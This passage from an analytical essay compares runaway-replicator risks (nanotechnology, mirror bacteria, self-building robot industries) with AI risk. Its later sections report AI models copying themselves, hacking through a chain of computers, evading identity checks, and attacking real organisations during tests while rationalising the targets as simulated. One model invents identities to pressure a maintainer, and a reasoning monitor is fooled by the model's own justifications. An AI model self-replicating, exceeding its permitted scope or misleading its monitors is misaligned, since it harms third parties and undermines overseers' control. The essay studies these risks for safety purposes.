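Ellen expected the process to take at most a few hundred years, but left the calculation of rates to others. The main numerical support is the roughly exponential growth of technology's energy use over the past thousand years. If that growth continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead, about 600 kelvins, in less than 400 years. By the simple formula Freitas used for the Earth's heat balance, keeping the surface that hot would take about 3.5 × 10^18 watts on top of sunlight. That is some 170,000 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level in 400 years if it grew by about 3 per cent a year,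 and in about 600 years at 2 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to any civilisation whose energy use never stops growing, with or without AI, so it isn't evidence that selection among machine parts would cause the growth.

### Can a capable system protect its own design?

Critics mostly objected to the claim that control must fail. They argued that a very capable AI system that cared about people would also know about this danger. It could store its goals in many places, compare the copies constantly and repair any that had changed. It could build its factories from simple machines that don't learn, and leave a wide margin for error. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a more intelligent engineer should do better. One commenter thought the system might suppress selection so well that selection would have no measurable effect before the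 Sun died.

In her reply, Ellen first accepts that some errors are easy to correct. If a cosmic ray changes one bit, the system can compare it with a stored copy. But in other cases there is no correct copy to compare with. Whether the word "kill" is an error in a program's output depends on whether the program is discussing a film, a parliamentary bill or a person. A neural network may respond harmfully only to a rare input, and finding that response in advance can take an impossible amount of computing. When the system also includes mines and factories that change as it learns, even defining an error becomes hard.

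The reply also implies that intelligence is partly self-defeating, because a more capable system can model more of the world but also changes it more, which leaves more to model. A controller that never changes will become out of date, while one that learns may also drift and need a second controller to correct it, which will then need a third.

This last difficulty is less serious than it seems, because controllers can check each other instead of forming an endless series. In the 1950s von Neumann showed that a computer made of unreliable parts can work reliably as long as each part fails rarely enough. His result covers faults in carrying out a known calculation, though, not mistakes about which calculation to do. It protects a fixed set of goals better than it protects the system's judgement about how to achieve them.

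Control also doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a harmful variant copies itself 50 times a year and the system removes each copy after a week on average. A copy then leaves

50 × 7/365 ≈ 0.96

new copies before its removal, so the variant slowly dies out. If removal takes two weeks, each copy leaves about 1.9 and the variant spreads. Success depends on whether the system can find every important kind of variant faster than it copies itself.

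Ellen would answer that selection favours the variants that the system can't find. This is a reasonable worry about a hidden flaw in a neural network, but it is less convincing about the end of human life. A change that made the Earth uninhabitable would show up in the temperature, the air or the water, and the system could act on those measurements without knowing which parts were responsible. People have watched carbon dioxide rise for decades without stopping it, but largely because they disagree about who should pay. A system that cared about people, as the objection assumes, would have a strong reason to act.

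The argument therefore shows that keeping such machinery safe would take constant work and that good initial goals would not be enough, but it doesn't show that the work is impossible. For that, its supporters would have to show that a system always needs more control than it can have, and so far they have supported this mainly with analogies. One is the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which makes rats lose their fear of cats. It shows that a tiny organism can take over part of a far more capable one, but most of an infected rat's behaviour still serves the rat, and rats have not died out.

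### Whether both arguments can be true

All three accounts depend on variation and selection, but they find them in different places.

| | harsimony's replicators | Hendrycks's AI agents | Landry and Ellen's machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Blueprints, through copying errors | Designs from competing developers | Parts and programs inside one system |
| What spreads | Machines that copy themselves fastest | Agents that companies and armies prefer | Parts that get themselves maintained and rebuilt |
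| Most promising safeguard | Error correction and encryption | Rules that make harmful traits unprofitable | Never letting the machinery do without people |
| Main weakness of the argument | Treats every malfunction as an alignment problem | Doesn't show that selfish traits must win | Doesn't show that control must fail |

The reduction claim and the evolution claim can both describe the same machine, because a replicator that evolved intelligence would end up much like an AI system that evolved a tendency to spread. But neither claim covers every danger. The poisonous ants could be dangerous without evolving or having any intelligence of their own, and an AI system with a badly stated goal could be dangerous without evolving.

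The two claims also lead to conflicting advice. harsimony would rely on alignment to control replicators that evolve, whereas Ellen thinks evolution eventually defeats alignment. If selection can turn a simple machine into a misaligned intelligence, it may also be able to undo the alignment of an AI system that maintains and rebuilds itself. If error correction and careful monitoring can hold selection back, they may protect the AI system, but then the replicator never evolves into an AI problem. Someone could believe that selection is weak in one case and strong in the other, but would need a separate argument for each.

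Making a machine depend on something that only people supply works against both kinds of evolution. Nanotechnologists proposed this safeguard first, and examples include Drexler's vitamin and the salt from Earth that Ellery and Eiben proposed. For self-sustaining AI, the equivalent would be to keep people in charge of the mines and factories that chips come from. This would be harder to maintain than a nanofactory's dependence on feedstock, because machines could run the chip factories more cheaply, and the cost of keeping people there would rise every year.

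## 2024 to 2026: Evidence from self-copying software, AI agents and mirror life

For decades, both sides of this dispute argued mostly from analogies and calculations. Researchers have since watched language models copy themselves and attack real organisations during tests, and biologists have warned against making mirror life, a replicator that would have no intelligence.

### Models told to copy themselves

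In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two language models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran each model inside a program that let it run commands on a computer and read the output. They told the model to replicate itself on that computer and did not intervene further. A trial succeeded if a second, separate copy was running at the end and could do everything the first could. Qwen succeeded in nine out of ten trials, and Llama in five out of ten.

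Copying sometimes took more than 30 steps. Neither model refused. In three trials, Llama never worked out what copying itself would involve. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs over the same connection and shut down the one running its own language model.

Five successes in ten trials give only a rough measure, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. The paper's title also overstates the result. The models began in the folder that contained their own files, on a machine with room for two copies, and a person had told them what to do. In a further test, a system copied itself before it was switched off, but only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and sent an instruction to replicate. The experiment showed that a model can copy itself when everything it needs is within reach, which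 is much easier than escaping.

Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models because a commercial model runs on its developer's servers. An agent built on a commercial model can copy its own program to another computer, but the copy must still send every question to the developer and stops when the developer turns the server off. This is Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a constructor stops working if it loses the signal. The safeguard works well for AI as long as nobody else has the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), but publishing the weights removes it permanently.

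### Breaking in and moving on

An AI system that spread on its own would also have to pay for or steal computers and keep its copies running. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided the problem into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

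A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reported an AI model that broke into a test computer, transferred its own weights and started a working copy. The copy then broke into another computer and did the same, and the chain continued for three hops. In earlier experiments, researchers had given the model access to the destination computer. Palisade also tested Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic keeps that model's weights private, so the researchers gave it a different model's weights to install, and it succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

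If each hop in a chain succeeded 81 per cent of the time, a chain of three hops would be completed about 53 per cent of the time. But copies don't have to form a single chain, so one failed attempt doesn't have to stop the others from spreading. If each copy makes one attempt per round, the population grows on average by a factor of 1.81 per round, and ten rounds turn one copy into an average of about 377.

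The speed is also familiar. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes

144 × 8 / 1 = 1,152 seconds,

or about 19 minutes, which is close to the 1,000 seconds Drexler gave his assembler. What such a program would run short of is suitable computers. Few homes have a machine that can run a model this size, and the owner of an expensive one has reason to notice when something else is using it. Computers of this kind limit the program much as scarce elements limit Freitas's replicators, though companies are building them as fast as they can.

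In September 2026 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* also reports that some experts think the internet is far too divided to be taken over this way. The three-hop experiment doesn't show which view is right, because its targets were test computers with no owners trying to remove the intruder.

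### Copying without planning

Programs have spread between computers for decades without any intelligence. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, only 376 bytes long, doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes it had reached most of the roughly 75,000 computers it could infect. A language model that takes 19 minutes to send copies itself more than a hundred times more slowly than Slammer did at first. But Slammer could exploit only one flaw, and Microsoft had published a repair six months earlier, so every computer with the repair was safe from every copy of the worm, just as a missing vitamin would stop every copy of a simple replicator.

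The planning is the more worrying part of the 2026 result, because a language model that finds one way in blocked can try another. Copying makes this worse, since defenders have to find and disable every copy, and any one of them may find a new way in.

An agent may also start copying itself because its own planning leads it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process regularly shuts parts of it down. The agent might choose to copy itself to do this even if no one mentions copying, whereas at Fudan copying was the task. A replicator with a fixed program makes no such choice. It can copy itself only if its designer gave it the means, and an inspector can find out whether the designer did.

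### What copies inherit

Supporters of the evolution claim expect self-copying AI to vary and adapt as living things do. Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* with small models that reproduced in several ways. Some copied their own weights with random changes, and others trained a new model on text they had written. The models evolved, improving under selection and adapting to narrow niches.

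Selection also lowered the language models' mutation rates. This happens in nature too, since most mutations do harm, but no organism can copy its DNA perfectly. A language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, after which its descendants are all identical and, by Price's equation, selection among them produces no change. Hintze suggests that this may limit the models' evolution. Nanotechnologists had hoped to stop replicators from evolving by adding error correction, and in these experiments selection itself made copying more accurate.

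The result weakens the part of the evolution claim that depends on copying errors. It has less bearing on competition among companies' AI systems, where developers supply the variation. A capable model could also introduce variation deliberately. Hintze found that leading models can already write small self-copying models, although it remains impractical for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. A model that designs its successor is planning rather than evolving as bacteria do, so its own goals matter more than the error rate.

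### Agents that mistook the internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The attempts lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

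The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a harmful package to a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way it needed an email address. One provider asked for a phone number, which the model couldn't pay for, so it found another provider that didn't require one. Similar identity checks had held back the models in the RepliBench tests the year before.

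Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the record with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same computer output without the task's history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but it was biased towards whatever interpretation let the task continue.

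Two other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and came to the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but stopping was partly luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

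Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done. It described the failures as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that properly cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented the incidents, which supports Peterson and colleagues' case for secure computing.

Isolation offers no protection when people deliberately provide the connection, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5 that July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people or organisations. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's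 maintainer. The attempt failed. The institute found that the model often continued after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

### Could a fixed replicator fail this way?

A simple replicator can respond wrongly to its surroundings. Suppose an engineer builds one that copies itself only when a gauge shows the pressure inside a sealed vessel. If the gauge sticks at that pressure, the machine will copy itself outside the vessel too. The engineer can make this much less likely by fitting three gauges and allowing copying only when all three show the right pressure.

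Extra evidence helped Mythos 5 much less. It had many signs that the internet was real, but it explained each of them away, so they all failed for the same reason. Unlike a gauge, a system that judges whether it may continue a task is also pursuing that task, which can bias its judgement in a consistent direction.

Evolution might give replicators a similar bias. Machines whose gauges tended to stick in the position that permits copying would leave more descendants, if they passed the fault on. But this would take many generations, whereas Mythos 5 showed its bias within a single task. It would also require heritable errors, which a designer can make very rare.

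Fixed programs can also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. But people had written the software to do this, and investigators who examined it could find the instructions. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

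The replays also show a difference in what a test can prove. An ordinary program that starts from the same state with the same inputs does the same thing every time. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one starting point can lead to an attack in one run and not in the next. If the chance of misbehaviour in each run is p, then

chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)^n.

Something went wrong in nine of the 43 runs in the British test. At that rate, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no failures. If the rate were one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. These calculations assume that the tests resemble the situations in which the model is later used. Anthropic, for example, had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real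 and had no solution within the permitted area.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. However, the successors acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

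Anthropic also ran its monitoring systems on the records. The systems that can block a model's actions as it works reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and no harm was being done. Drexler had hoped AI systems could control other AI systems. This case suggests that a monitor works better when it assesses the evidence without reading the justifications of the system it is checking.

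### Safe because it is weak

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. Its reasons are that the models are unlikely to be hiding dangerous abilities and that severe misalignment is unlikely. Safeguards add redundancy, because they would probably prevent the worst results if those two reasons turned out to be wrong.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods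 would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

If, for illustration, three independent reasons each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If only one of them provides any support, the chance of error is one in ten. METR relied on the reason that gets weaker with every new model.

Phoenix and Drexler's case for the nanofactory also rested on its limited ability. A fabricator built in 2040 to the same design would be no more capable than one built today, so the argument would hold as long as people kept to the design. For AI, the same argument will stop holding at some point, and nobody knows when, because the industry is working to make its products more capable.

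Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing. Earlier in the year, METR had gathered evidence more directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would end up running outside their control. These companies have both the weights of the most capable models and the computers to run them, so a model there would have to do the least to start running outside their control.

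### A replicator with no intelligence

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It would work internally just as an ordinary bacterium does, but the molecules of other organisms would fit its molecules badly, as a right hand fits a left glove.

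In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against ever creating mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up. The group argued that mirror bacteria would probably escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and many of the other predators that keep bacteria in check could not attack them. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

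Mirror bacteria might not find enough to eat, since they could make little use of most of the sugars and proteins in nature. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Slow growth might also be enough if nothing ate the bacteria. Ordinary bacteria in the sea multiply quickly but die at nearly the same rate. If a mirror bacterium doubled once every ten days, a hypothetical rate, and nothing ate it, it would double 36 times in a year and have about 69 billion descendants, the same number that Drexler's replicator reaches in ten hours. Real growth would depend on the food supply.

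A mirror bacterium is a hard case for the reduction claim, because it couldn't plan, deceive anyone or search for weaknesses. It wouldn't need to outsmart humanity, which harsimony thought a replicator would have to do, because the immune system would fail to recognise it and so wouldn't stop it. The evolution claim doesn't explain the danger either. A mirror bacterium would evolve, as all bacteria do, but it would be dangerous from the first day.

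Mirror bacteria are also an exception to the most reassuring argument in the nanotechnology debate, which is that a runaway replicator takes difficult engineering that nobody has a reason to do. A bacterium already has all five functions that such a machine would need. Building a mirror version would still be enormously difficult in practice, but the builder could copy a design that has survived billions of years of evolution.

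The other safeguards help less than they would with machines. A designer could give a mirror bacterium a version of Drexler's vitamin, but "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," published in *Science*, argues that nobody should create mirror organisms even with such protections. An assembler's blueprint can be designed to stop working if anything in it changes, but a living cell needs a genome that tolerates some mutations. Anyone with the cell could also remove the protection deliberately.

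### Who would have to build it

Supporters of the reduction claim can reply that mirror bacteria won't appear by themselves, and that people would have to build them, perhaps with the help of AI, so the danger still comes from intelligence. The *Science* paper estimated that building them would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances. A ribosome alone contains about 50 proteins and three long strands of RNA, and a builder would have to make mirror versions of nearly all of them and get them to work together.

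Some AI-risk writers expect AI to shorten this kind of work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN in September 2026 that a self-improving AI system might synthesise its own life forms in an automated laboratory. In the same story, which Scripps News also ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole. A mirror cell would be far harder to build than a virus. Xing's objection is a good reason to doubt a quick success, but AI systems that can run and interpret many experiments will get better at this kind of trial and error, so a decade may be too long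 an estimate.

The reply is true, but it doesn't support the reduction claim. Every technology needs a builder, and if that were enough to make a danger part of AI safety, bridge collapses would be part of it too. Well-meaning scientists could make a mirror bacterium to produce useful drugs, without any misaligned AI being involved, and release it by accident. AI safety can help by making sure that AI systems refuse to assist, but it can't make the organism harmless once it exists.

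The AI-first claim holds up somewhat better. A friendly superintelligence might design treatments, or mirror viruses that attack mirror bacteria. But protecting every forest and ocean would be much harder than treating patients, and a simpler remedy that requires no AI is not to build the bacteria.

Joy's relinquishment seems to suit mirror life better than it suited nanotechnology as a whole. The main practical attraction of mirror life is mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without a living cell, so the drugs, like a nanofactory, don't require a free-living replicator. The parallel with nanofactories is imperfect because mirror bacteria might one day make such drugs more cheaply than chemists can, whereas a nanofactory is cheaper without the replicator.

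Scientists disagree about where research on mirror-image biology should stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China has made large mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on mirror molecules as useful and distinct from making mirror life. Others would stop before building a working mirror ribosome, since it would help make both mirror molecules and mirror life. Meetings in Paris and Manchester addressed these questions in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock in January 2026, it listed mirror life among the threats and noted that governments had no coordinated plan.

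A similar agreement for AI would be much harder to reach. Few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell, nobody sells one, and the scientists closest to making one were among the first to object. AI companies already have more than a billion users, and a ban would have to cover their most valuable products, which are AI systems capable of planning. Inspectors could also watch for the large-scale chemistry that mirror proteins require, but they would have no similar way to detect stolen model weights.

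### Robots that build the factories

Discussing Elon Musk's plans for large numbers of robots that could build more of themselves, Soares described to CNN a machine that would combine the two dangers. Once robots can make the power stations and the factories that produce more robots, he said, "that is in some sense a new mechanical life form". He thought people might pass, without noticing, a point after which they could no longer turn the AI off.

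In Phoenix and Drexler's terms, such an industry would go from needing help to copy itself to needing none, because its robots would mine the materials and its AI would provide the instructions. It would grow like a replicator and get round obstacles like an optimiser, so neither the safeguards for fabricators nor a shut-off switch would be enough.

Robots that build robots would multiply slowly compared with grey goo. A million robots doubling every year would take 13 years to reach eight billion, and the new mines and power stations they needed would be easy to see. As Scripps News notes, Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his robots, and none of them builds others. Xing objected more generally that laws need a chain of physical evidence, and that appeals to a superintelligence no one can understand don't provide one.

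Soares's robots are easier to study in that way than most of his scenarios. An industry that still depends on people for chips, spare parts or electricity stops when they stop supplying them, however clever its software is. Governments could list these inputs and track whether the list gets shorter. The industry might well stop needing people for the last input without anyone noticing, since the change would probably look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, but there would have been years of warning as the earlier inputs came off the list.
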